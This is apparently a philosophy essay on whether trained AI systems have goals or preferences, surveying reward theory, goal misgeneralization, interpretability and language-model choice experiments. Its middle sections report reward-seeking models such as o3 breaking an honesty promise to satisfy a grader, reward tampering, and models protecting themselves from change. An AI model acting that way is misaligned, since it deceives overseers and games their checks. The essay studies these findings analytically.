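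The brain's reward system compares the reward it receives with the reward it predicted. Arpaly and Schroeder identify desires with the states that register received reward, while Pober identifies them with the states that predict it. In one of Pober's examples, Marge finds the thought of frog legs disgusting, tries them so as not to upset her host, and loves them. If her brain was already set up to learn from that taste, Arpaly and Schroeder's theory seems to imply that she wanted frog legs before she tasted them. On Pober's theory, she can start to want them once she expects them to be rewarding.

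The versions also differ on addiction. An addict's reward system consistently predicts more reward from the drug than the drug brings. Arpaly and Schroeder treat this inflated prediction as a mistake rather than as part of what the addict wants for its own sake, and they think the mistake can reduce the addict's responsibility. Pober treats the inflated prediction itself as a state of desire.

### Learning that gives a system goals

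Fred Dretske, who was Schroeder's teacher, also thought that learning is necessary for acting on one's thoughts. Suppose a bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in front of the bird. The pellets taste good, so the bird learns to peck when it is in that state. The state now causes pecking because it occurs when red pellets are present, so Dretske counts the pecking as an action that a thought controls.

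Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, objects that Dretske's account is too broad. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, a program compares its answers with the correct labels and adjusts the network's connections. A pattern inside AlexNet that correlates with pictures of pandas comes to cause the answer "panda" because of that correlation, so AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions. But it doesn't seem to pursue anything, and like a heart, it has a function but no goal.

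Butlin's amendment requires the learning to be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that it uses information about how outputs affect later inputs to get more reward over a series of steps. DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score, meets this condition. A move that scores nothing may be the only way to reach a position where points are available, and DQN can learn to make that move because its training credits earlier moves for later reward. AlexNet does not meet the condition, because its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, and its training method would ignore such an effect if there were one.

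Suppose engineers train another network to copy DQN by giving it screens labelled with the moves DQN made. The copy might play exactly as well, but Butlin denies that it has goals. DQN makes its moves because of what they lead to, while the copy learned only which move goes with which screen. Butlin makes a similar point about language models trained only to predict the next word, since their outputs during that training don't affect their later inputs.

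The scoring cart also fails Butlin's test, because it computes the best route without having learned anything. Dennett asked Dretske why evolution or design couldn't take the place of learning. Butlin answers that thermostats would then count as agents, and so would a plant whose flowers change colour in midsummer. This is a reasonable worry about thermostats, but when a travel time changes, the scoring cart can work out which route is now best. It would be odd to say that the cart has less claim to a goal than a program that slowly learned the same choices.

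In Butlin's theory, a goal is a standard by which a system's outputs succeed or fail, and the system's history of learning sets that standard. Butlin isn't trying to explain what it is to have a goal in mind, so someone could agree that the scoring cart has no goal in this sense and still think that it prefers B. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) also separates this minimal agency from a more demanding kind. Butlin thinks that learners that use a model of their environment to search ahead can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons.

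### What happens when learning stops

Engineers often stop training a policy once it is good enough. Butlin holds that such a system is still an agent, because its outputs result from the right kind of learning. A system that starts by choosing at random becomes an agent gradually, as learning explains more of its behavior.

The reward theory of desire gives nearly the opposite result. A system that chooses at random at the start of training may already want high scores, because it is already set up to learn from them. If an engineer later deletes the learning program, the system still chooses exactly as it did before, but it no longer wants high scores, because they can no longer produce a learning signal. If the engineer only switches the program off, the system might be like Louis when he is asleep.

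This seems wrong about people. Someone who could no longer learn from rewards would presumably still want to eat. Arpaly and Schroeder can partly answer this, because the brain system that learns from rewards also helps to start actions, and someone without it might do very little. Engineers can separate learning from acting much more cleanly, which makes the theory harder to apply to a finished policy. Pober's version is easier to apply to a system that keeps its estimates, because a cart that still predicts a total of 6 from the path through the depot still expects reward. That reasoning doesn't cover a policy that contains no predictions.

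Butlin's view faces a different problem. DQN and its copy could in principle end up with the same connections, and then one would have goals and the other wouldn't, even though no test of their current behavior could tell them apart. Butlin likewise accepts that a perfect replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, wouldn't be an agent until it had learned something. Readers who find this hard to believe will probably want an account in which preferences depend on what the system is like now.

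### Reward as a cause of behaviour

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that a system trained with reward does not necessarily seek reward. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and these need not have reward as their goal. Textbooks commonly describe a reinforcement-learning agent as trying to maximize reward, which on Turner's view confuses the effect of training with the goal of the trained system.

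Suppose someone trains a robot to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a reward button whenever it does so. While it works, the robot's network is processing information about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens tendencies such as picking up rubbish when it sees some. If the robot later learns how the button works, Turner sees no reason for it to press the button itself, since training has never strengthened a choice it made in order to get the button pressed. If the robot cares about tidying up, it also has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to press buttons instead.

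Turner calls a system a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can't have both. This definition makes it possible to test whether a system is a reward optimizer, at least if the system understands the choice.

The fact that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward doesn't show that reward becomes their objective. If the robot gets reward only for reaching a certain place, and that place is marked by the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching the place or for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but people mostly want other things.

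Another objection appeals to proofs that some learning methods always end up with the policy that gets the most reward. Turner replies that a person who learned this way would inevitably become a drug addict, even if the drugs were on the other side of the world, because the drugs' high reward would eventually raise the estimated value of every step toward them. Real systems don't explore thoroughly enough for these proofs to apply, and a robot that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself.

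Turner later added that the essay is about policy-gradient methods that don't learn a model of the environment. The argument is much weaker for planners such as R-Max, an algorithm that Butlin describes. R-Max learns one table of the reward it can expect in each state and another of where each action leads. It then looks several steps ahead and takes the first action in the sequence with the highest predicted total reward. The objective it uses in this search is very like the reward function. But R-Max plans with its learned table, not the reward function itself, so if its learning stopped and engineers then changed the rewards, it would keep heading for the states that used to be rewarded.

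### Objectives that training produces by accident

Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that training can produce a system that uses its own objective to search for good options. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) summarizes their point that this inner objective may differ from the outer objective the designers specified.

For example, suppose a trained cart receives current travel times, and its network has learned to subtract 2.5 parcels per minute instead of two. It scores A, B and C at 0, 3 and 2.5, so it makes the same choices as the scoring cart on an ordinary day. But if B slows to 2.4 minutes, the trained cart scores B at 2 and takes C, although B's delivery score is 3.2 and C's is 3. Training could easily fail to correct this difference if B always took either 2 minutes or much longer.

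Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate a related failure they called goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps the abilities it learned in training but uses them to pursue the wrong thing. Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, so going right earned as much reward as going for the coin.

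The experimenters then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It sometimes hit a coin that was in its way, so the number of coins it collected means little without a comparison. In a later repetition, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

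When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent was much more likely to go for the coin in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result for agents trained with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of each level, which then went for coins wherever they were placed. So CoinRun doesn't show that trained systems always learn the wrong goal. But even the successful agents had learned to go for coins, not for the reward of 10. Nothing in the experiment suggests that they would stop going for coins if the coins no longer gave a reward after training.

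The original agent's goal is less clear. It might have been heading for the wall at the end of each level or just going right, so the experimenters made the wall permeable to tell which. The agent has a critic, which estimates future reward during training, and an actor, which picks the moves. The critic's estimates were highest when the character was next to the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. But the actor moved the character straight through the wall all 114 times it got there.

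The agent's behaviour is better evidence about preference here than the critic's estimates, because the actor doesn't read those estimates when it picks a move, just as the table cart never reads its column of scores. The behaviour suggests a tendency to go right. Someone who identifies preferences with representations of value might instead say that the agent prefers being at the wall, because the critic rates it highest.

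In another game, agents got a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so picking up every key led to more reward. When the experimenters reversed the proportions, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of the keys were useless. They had learned to pursue keys, a means to the reward, even when more keys no longer helped.

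These results don't establish that the agents contained an inner objective. Langosco and colleagues say that a system can misgeneralize without searching for anything, and "go right" could be a simple reaction to the screen. Going right can still count as a goal on Dennett's view. In a small grid, Langosco and colleagues applied Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices to a policy that reliably went to where the goal had been in training. The comparison gave a 0.9999 probability that this policy was an agent, and about 0.07 for a policy that had memorized one path and moved at random elsewhere.

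### Models that act on beliefs about reward

The CoinRun agent couldn't have wanted reward as such, because it had no concept of reward. Language models, however, have learned a great deal from text about how people train AI. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this knowledge affects the models' behavior. It defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that the model represents its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

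A model that tries to satisfy the grader is hard to detect, because if the grader rewards what the developers want, the model behaves just like one that tries to do what the developers want. The experimenters therefore gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs by training them on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and the company's leaders wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders wanted the task finished. Both sets put the grader and the leaders in conflict because a model that learned only what the grader rewards might infer that everyone else wants it too.

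The experimenters then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. They did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
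| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. As training went on, the model also sided with the grader more often on harmless matters of coding style. The experimenters then tested the method on versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please.

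This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce more than habits. The late model's choices depended heavily on what it believed about reward, although no grader was rewarding it during the test. Højmark and colleagues also cite internal evidence from Anthropic, whose researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

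This is weaker evidence that these models want reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their definition also covers a model that satisfies graders only to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding changes to itself. A model might also treat the grader's standards as a guide to what counts as doing the task properly.

Turner returned to the subject in *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, arguing that a model that passes a test by storing the expected answers has found a loophole in the task but hasn't necessarily tried to increase a reward signal. Turner points to an experiment in which Anthropic gradually encouraged a model to tamper with its own reward function, and the model did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials. But Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than it seemed in 2022, because language models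 already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start.

### Goals that come from people

Even if a trained system has an objective, one could argue that the objective belongs to its designers. Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argues that AI systems can pursue goals on their own, but that people set those goals. Any further goals a system sets for itself are sub-goals of the ones it was built for. In Popa's example, a program that monitors people's mental health overestimates the risk of self-harm when the signs are unclear, which makes sense only because its designers wanted to encourage people to seek help.

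The CoinRun agent is a problem for Popa's claim about goals, because nobody wanted it to run to the end of the level, and running past the coin is not a sub-goal of getting it. Popa's argument is stronger on responsibility, its main concern, because the agent's designers can be responsible for what it does without sharing its aim.

The philosopher John Searle drew a related distinction between derived and original intentionality, or aboutness. Ink marks on a page have derived intentionality because they are about something only because people use them that way. Searle held that thoughts have original intentionality, which doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation, and that a computer's states have only derived intentionality, like the ink. On this view, "the cart prefers B" describes the cart's choices in terms of purposes that belong to people.

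Dennett replies in the essay *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* by imagining that you want to see the twenty-fifth century, so you freeze yourself in a capsule and build a robot to protect it. The robot has to find energy, avoid dangers and make its own plans for centuries, and it may end up with aims you would never have chosen. Dennett argues that if its aims are merely derived from yours, then ours are derived too, because natural selection built us to preserve our genes. He concludes that nobody has original intentionality in Searle's sense.

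A defender of Searle can answer that natural selection has no purposes, so we can't have borrowed ours from it. But this implies that if one of two identical carts had a maker and the other came together by accident, only the accidental cart could have aims of its own. Searle would deny aims to both, because he thought that original intentionality depends on the causal powers of brains. That argument doesn't rely on where the cart's goals came from.

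### Reward as evidence

de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, separates two roles that reward usually has in theories of learning. It teaches the system, and it is also what the system tries to get. In people, it is hard to find one thing that does both. Signals from food, sex and injury are simple enough to teach us. But if we were trying to maximize those signals, then love and science would only be ways of getting them, and the best life would consist of pressing a button that produced them. If we say instead that reward is the achievement of goals we have acquired, such as proving a theorem, we have to explain how we learned to value those goals, and that learning would need a target of its own.

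De Font-Reaulx proposes that reward signals are evidence about basic value, meaning what we are trying to get. Similarly, signals from the retina help us judge how far away something is, but we are judging the distance, not the signal. On this view, we can discount an artificially produced reward once we know where it came from, as we can with an optical illusion. People can also revise their estimates of basic value without any new reward. For example, someone may want a donut less after reading that it contains 600 calories.

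This explains well why a person might refuse to press the button, but it is harder to say what the signals are evidence of. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in motivation and doesn't claim that anything in the world corresponds to it. Kurt, for example, might try to maximize holiness even if nothing is holy. But a signal can be misleading only if there is something it can misrepresent. De Font-Reaulx describes a mind whose target is healthy eating but whose reward signals track sugar. We would need to know what makes healthy eating its target, since it has learned from its rewards to seek sugar.

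### What follows for the trained cart

The trained cart makes one choice per trip, and that choice doesn't affect its options on the next trip. Engineers call this a bandit problem. Butlin says that systems for solving bandit problems generally aren't agents, because they don't have to exploit the effects of their outputs on later inputs. The cart therefore has no goals in Butlin's sense, either during training or afterwards. It could have goals if taking route C today left more parcels for tomorrow and it learned to take this into account. It would then keep those goals after it stopped learning. Butlin's condition may be sensible for goals, but it seems too strict for preferences, since Nora can prefer tea to coffee without considering how her choice will affect tomorrow's drinks.

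On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, the cart may have wanted high scores during training if, for the cart, the number it received represented a good delivery. If its maker has since removed the learning program, it wants nothing now. On Pober's version of the theory, the cart can still want B more than C if its network predicts more reward from B. However, a network that only turns menus into routes may not predict anything.

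If Turner is right, training strengthened whatever made the cart take B, whether or not that involved comparing routes. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, the cart has an inner objective only if its network searches for the best route by some rule, and that rule may differ from the delivery score. The cart can't be reward-seeking the way o3 was, because its only input is a menu and nothing has given it beliefs about graders.

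According to Popa, the cart's goal of delivering parcels comes from its maker. If Dennett is right, the cart can still have goals as real as ours, but only if attributing them to it helps someone predict what it will do.

De Font-Reaulx's proposal suggests a test that the maker could have run during training. Suppose the cart stored an estimate of 2 for route A, and a fault in the scoring program then gave it a reward of 40 for taking A. If each correction was half the error, the estimate would jump to 21 and the cart would start to prefer A to B. A system that treated reward as evidence could learn about the fault and return the estimate to 2. The trained cart can't be told about the fault, so it would have to take route A repeatedly and receive the correct score before it went back to B.

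## Experiments on the choices and internal states of trained systems

We can't tell from the trained cart's choices whether its network compares routes or only reacts to menus. Researchers can examine the inside of a real network, change part of it, and see how its behavior changes. They have also given language models thousands of choices between tasks to see whether the models choose consistently and what influences their choices.

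### Networks that plan

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid but can't pull them, so one wrong push may make the level impossible to finish. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game from reward, without a built-in model of what its moves do. They used linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a network's internal activity, to predict whether the network would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. The predicted directions mostly formed routes from boxes to targets, which looks like a plan.

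A probe could also find a plan that the network never uses. To test whether the network used the plan, Bush and colleagues edited it. In 200 specially made levels, the network could walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one, and it normally took the short one. They added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short path and the pattern for a direction to the start of the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the network solved the level by the long path 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random patterns of similar size. When they edited the route for a box instead, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

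In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out how a similar network builds its plan. The network extends routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, one square at a time. If a route runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last steps, so another route can take over. When two routes conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker. The network stores these routes in 59 channels of its memory. Erasing what those channels had carried over from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

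This is much more like the scoring cart than the table cart. Bush and colleagues give examples of the network planning while walls appear and disappear, which resembles the flood test. But it isn't clear that anything in the network is a score. The strength of a route is a tendency to move along it, so it may be closer to an instruction than an estimate of how good the route is. A dispositionalist can say that the network prefers routes that work. A representationalist would first want to know why one route becomes stronger than another.

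A change in a network's information is also easy to mistake for a change in its goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) describes a network that looks for cheese in a maze and has 11 channels that track where the cheese is. Editing one channel sent the network towards other squares. The experimenters scored how readily it took the path to a chosen square on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. But a mouse fooled about where the cheese is will also go to the wrong square, and it will still want cheese. In Millikan's terms, the channel could be an inventory ("the cheese is here") or a shopping list ("go here"), and we can't tell which just by sending the network to a new square.

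A network can also work out a good option without taking it. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) found that the chess network Leela uses information about moves as far as seven ahead, though this depends heavily on the type of puzzle. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles whose solutions Leela finds and then "forgets". It attributes this to learned priors, roughly Leela's general estimate of which moves tend to be good, overriding the look-ahead. On Hausman's account, the look-ahead would be at most a partial evaluation. An engineer who relied only on the look-ahead would predict the wrong move in these puzzles.

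### Tasks that language models choose

Many studies ask language models which option they would prefer but don't have them act on the answer. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. The paper uses "preference" to mean a stable disposition to choose, so its results bear mainly on the consistency and dispositional views.

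In the first experiment, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as sorting 10 words or 20. Some tasks were tedious, like writing numbers as Roman numerals, and others were creative, like inventing metaphors. For the same amount of output, models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, so they weren't just avoiding long answers. This gap tended to be larger in models with greater general ability. The correlation was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that don't, though the second result could easily be chance (p = 0.10).

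In the second experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from the website Quora, but 20 were "leisure" questions, written to elicit the kind of text that models produce when they can write about anything. Another model classed 336 of 400 such free essays as contemplative. Leisure questions ranked highest for nearly every model, while recommendations and ethical judgements ranked low for all 20 models. The typical gap between the highest and lowest categories was over 600 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings, which means that a model picks the higher category about 97% of the time.

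Wang and colleagues also estimated how much particular features of a question affect a model's choice when the others stay the same. The last column below converts each estimate into the chance that a model picks a question with that feature over a similar one at the reference level.

| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Chance of picking it |
|---|---|---|
| A very helpful answer is possible | +204 | 76% |
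| High risk of harm | −120 | 33% |
| The honest answer would be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| Obscene | −463 | 7% |

The third experiment used professional jobs from 44 occupations. Scientific and technical work ranked highest, and real estate ranked low. The rankings differed more between models than they did for the question categories, with rank correlations of about 0.5 to 0.6 compared with a median of 0.79.

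Wang and colleagues argue that developers didn't intend many of these preferences, since people want AI systems to do tedious work. If so, these preferences, like the agent that ran past the coin, count against Popa's claim that an AI system's goals come from its designers. But Wang and colleagues couldn't test versions of the models from before post-training, so they don't know where the preferences came from. The leisure result may also be less surprising than it sounds, because a model that tends to write contemplative text when free to write anything may pick a question that leads to such text because of the same tendency. We would learn more by making the leisure question harder to get and seeing whether the model still chose it.

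More capable models were also more consistent. Wang and colleagues measured how often a model's choices among three random questions formed a cycle, and found that cycles became less common as ability rose (r = −0.67). *Utility Engineering* had reported the same trend for what models say they prefer. Some of the weaker models, however, strongly favoured whichever option came first or second. Without those models, the correlation was −0.60 for questions and only −0.25 for jobs, which is indistinguishable from chance with 13 models. Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all models because a model that chooses by position is incoherent too. That is fair for judging whether a model ranks tasks, but part of the trend then comes from weak models choosing by position.

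### Identical options and irrelevant ones

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, examined such effects more closely by asking 12 models to choose between investment portfolios. Each portfolio had an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ, both in percent. They summarized each model's choices with the utility function:

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

All 12 models had a positive β, which means that they avoid risk, and the values ranged from about 0.003 to 0.011. Suppose one portfolio returns 6% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30%. With a β of 0.003, their utilities are about 5.6 and 7, so the riskier portfolio has the higher utility. Raising β to 0.011 changes the utilities to about 4.5 and −1, which puts the safer portfolio ahead.

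The models never favoured a portfolio with a lower return and more risk, and they rarely chose in cycles. They did much worse on two other tests. In one, options A and B were the same portfolio, so the models should have chosen each label equally often. In the other, Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the first two, which shouldn't have changed the odds of choosing one of those two over the other.

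| Model | No cycles | Identical options equally likely | Worse option makes no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |

The low scores for identical options are less damaging than they look, because a scoring cart also needs some way to break ties, and always taking the first option is a good one. The last column is a bigger problem. We would get a score of 0.122 if adding the worse portfolio changed the odds between the other two by a factor of about 15. The model may still favour the same portfolio, so its choices can still satisfy the weak axiom, but we can't treat the odds as a stable measure of how strongly it prefers one to the other. The good scores for cycles also come from averaging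 over both orders of the options, whereas someone who asks a model for advice sees only one order.

Buchanan and Foster treat the model's internal score for each possible answer, called a logit, as that answer's utility. The formula that turns logits into probabilities is the one economists use for noisy choice, and it has the same form as MacDermott and colleagues' model policies. But any network that picks words this way fits that form, even one with random weights. Within one menu, the logits always give a consistent ranking, so only comparisons between menus can show whether a model ranks the portfolios or just their labels.

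### Several orderings in one model

A model that chooses in cycles may still have a single ranking that it applies unreliably. Suppose it has a fixed score for each item, adds independent random noise to the scores each time it chooses, and picks the item with the higher total. If such a model picks x over y 60% of the time and y over z 70% of the time, it must pick x over z at least 70% of the time.

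In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) found that seven models broke this rule too often for noise to explain, even when the wording and order of the options stayed the same. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two cities had more people and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

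Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model has several consistent orderings and follows one of them on each occasion. They call this a "parliament of thoughts", and it can produce cycles for the same reason that Guala's hiring committee did. A statistical model with up to five orderings usually predicted choices between new pairs at least as well as one with a single ordering, and clearly better on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives. On the dilemmas, the effective number of orderings ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

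The results for cities are a good reason not to treat every ordering as a separate set of values. OLMo 3 7B needed 4.86 orderings there, even though which city is larger is a matter of fact. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one, which suggests that its information about Denver is unreliable. Chawla and colleagues therefore attribute the factual orderings to confusion and the moral ones to competing values. But the same method found both, so some of the moral orderings may also reflect confusion. Chawla and colleagues claim only that the models choose *as if* they had several orderings, and they can't rule out errors that are correlated between items.

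Greater ability doesn't guarantee a single ordering either. Gemma 4 31B had a single ordering on three of the tasks but about three orderings on jokes. Someone who identifies preference with consistent choice could say that the model prefers some people's survival to others' but has no settled preferences about jokes, which would be an ordinary thing to say about a person.

### Stated interests and chosen rooms

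If a model says it likes philosophy and then seeks it out, that is better evidence of a preference than either fact alone. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) asked three Claude models what they would like to talk about, then let each model explore four virtual rooms of letters. The letters in one room, the favourite, were about the model's stated interests. The other three rooms held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model, respectively. In some sessions, entering the favourite room cost 20 coins and entering the criticism room cost 2. In others, the favourite room paid 2 coins and the criticism room paid 20. A model that read letters at random would take about 25% of them from the favourite room.

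| Model | Free exploration | With costs | With rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% |

Without coins, the two newer models clearly did what they had said they would like, while Sonnet 3.7 read almost equally from every room. Opus 4 kept some of its preference even when following it was expensive. Guala looks for this kind of sensitivity to incentives in crabs and mice, but the coins had no use and nobody told the models whether to save or spend them, so ignoring them might have been sensible. Opus 4 also sometimes acted as if it had run out of coins when it had plenty, so its choices in the sessions with costs partly reflect mistakes about how many coins it had. Small differences in the table don't mean much because each cell covers ten sessions.

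### A direction that tracks preference

Choices can fit a ranking perfectly even if the chooser doesn't represent how good anything is, as the table cart's choices do. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for evaluative representations in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. By this they mean representations of how favourable something is to the model in its current context, rather than of what the thing is like. For example, an evaluative representation of an ice cream might represent it as good, rather than as cold.

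They used a pool of 6,000 tasks, which included maths problems, requests from real users and harmful requests. The models repeatedly chose which of two tasks to complete. Gilg and colleagues then gave each task a utility μ that fitted these choices. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report on the same project, gives the formula:

P(A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so two tasks with equal utilities are equally likely to be chosen, and a task whose utility is higher by 1 is chosen 84% of the time.

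Next, they showed the model one task at a time and recorded its internal activity, x, at the end of the prompt. They fitted a linear probe to predict the task's utility:

μ̂ = w·x + b

They call w the preference vector. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the measured utilities at about 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen.

When Gilg and colleagues left a whole topic out of the fitting, the correlations for that topic's tasks fell only to 0.83 and 0.87. Probes on a separate model that encodes the content of text did worse. Both results are evidence against the possibility that the original probe learned only to recognize kinds of task. If a model tends to choose maths tasks, such a probe could predict its choices by detecting maths problems, without detecting any evaluation of them.

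They also changed what the model preferred without changing the task. Telling it "you adore cheese" raised the probe's scores for tasks about cheese, and across such prompts, changes in score correlated closely with changes in choice (r = 0.95). In a harder test, they gave Gemma an evil persona and had the probe score 500 pairs of harmful and harmless tasks on the same topics. Each task came with a reply that carried out the request. The table gives the average score for harmful tasks minus the average for harmless ones.

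| Probe | Default Assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| On Gemma's activity | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| On the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Gemma's probe switched to rating the harmful tasks higher, but the text encoder's didn't. The encoder's gap still shrank a lot, so part of the change may come from how the conversation reads. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't hold every descriptive feature of the context fixed.

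Finally, they added the preference vector to Gemma's activity on the words of one task and subtracted it on the words of the other. With the vector scaled to 6% of the activity's average size, Gemma chose the boosted task about 99% of the time. Reversing the signs reduced this to about 1%. Random vectors of the same size had no effect. The earlier report, which used a probe from a later layer, had found a shift of only about 17%.

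So the preference vector affects Gemma's choices, unlike the column that the table cart never reads. Adding it to a task is like raising route B's score in the scoring cart. But this doesn't show how Gemma computes its scores, or whether it has a single setting, like the cart's charge per minute, that would make every tedious task less attractive. Steering also failed in Qwen with the methods Gilg and colleagues tried. They don't claim to have found the only preference vector, since other directions in the network also track preferences.

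### Whether the score is an evaluation

Gilg and colleagues conclude that the vector is an evaluative representation because it predicts choices, follows changes in preference and affects what Gemma chooses. These tests resemble the two conditions Butlin considered, which are that a state tracks how good something is and that it motivates a matching action.

The probe learned only from choices between tasks, but it also scored true statements higher than false ones, which makes the meaning of the vector less clear. The model may represent truth as good, or the vector may represent something like assent, which covers both accepting a statement and taking on a task. Gilg and colleagues cite Lu, Song and Wang, who found a single direction in another Qwen model that controlled judgements of both value and truth. If the vector represents only assent, it could still be enough for preference on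 Hausman's account, where an evaluation is just a ranking that influences choice, but not on the view that preferring a task means seeing something good in it.

In the earlier report, a probe on the base version of Gemma, which had learned only to predict text, also predicted the finished model's preferences, with a correlation of 0.63. The base model may already represent what the character it is writing values. Or it may have purely descriptive features that correlate with being valued, much as an animal could represent "this leads to food" without representing food as good. Post-training could then have turned those features into evaluations.

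### Whose preference it is

The evil persona and the default Assistant run on the same network, but their utilities had a correlation of −0.15. When the probe fitted to the Assistant was applied to the network's activity under the evil persona, its predictions still correlated weakly (0.24) with that persona's utilities. If the probe had tracked only the Assistant's preferences, that correlation would have been negative. Steering with the same vector also worked under six persona prompts, moving the rate at which a task was chosen from about 5% to about 95% on average. The personas therefore share some of the mechanism for choosing. This may not hold for characters that come from further training instead of a prompt, because probes showed essentially no transfer between the Assistant and a version of Qwen fine-tuned to be a sadist.

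Finding that a system uses the same machinery for different choices doesn't tell us whether it contains one chooser or two. Suppose the scoring cart gets a switch that sets the charge at either two parcels per minute or half a parcel per minute. It takes B in the first setting and A in the second, and stores the scores in the same part of its memory in both cases. We could describe this as one cart whose preferences depend on the switch, or as two choosers that the switch selects between, and examining the memory wouldn't tell us which description is right.

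For Dennett, the better description is the one that predicts more. That favours personas over models, since knowing that Gemma is playing a villain helps more to predict which tasks it will choose than knowing that it is Gemma. Gilg and colleagues also think personas are better candidates than models for having welfare, because welfare seems to require broadly consistent preferences. But the inconsistencies that Chawla and colleagues found persisted even within a single prompt, so a single persona may not have consistent preferences either.

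Some people instead picture a single agent behind all the characters, like an actor who plays a villain but has different tastes himself. We would then expect some preferences to persist whatever role the model plays, but Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of any. If there is no such agent, "Gemma prefers maths" is short for a claim about the Assistant, the character Gemma plays by default.

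### Whether the outcome matters to the system

None of these experiments tested Helm's idea of import. Wang and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences, and Gilg and colleagues don't take their results to show that models can feel good or bad.

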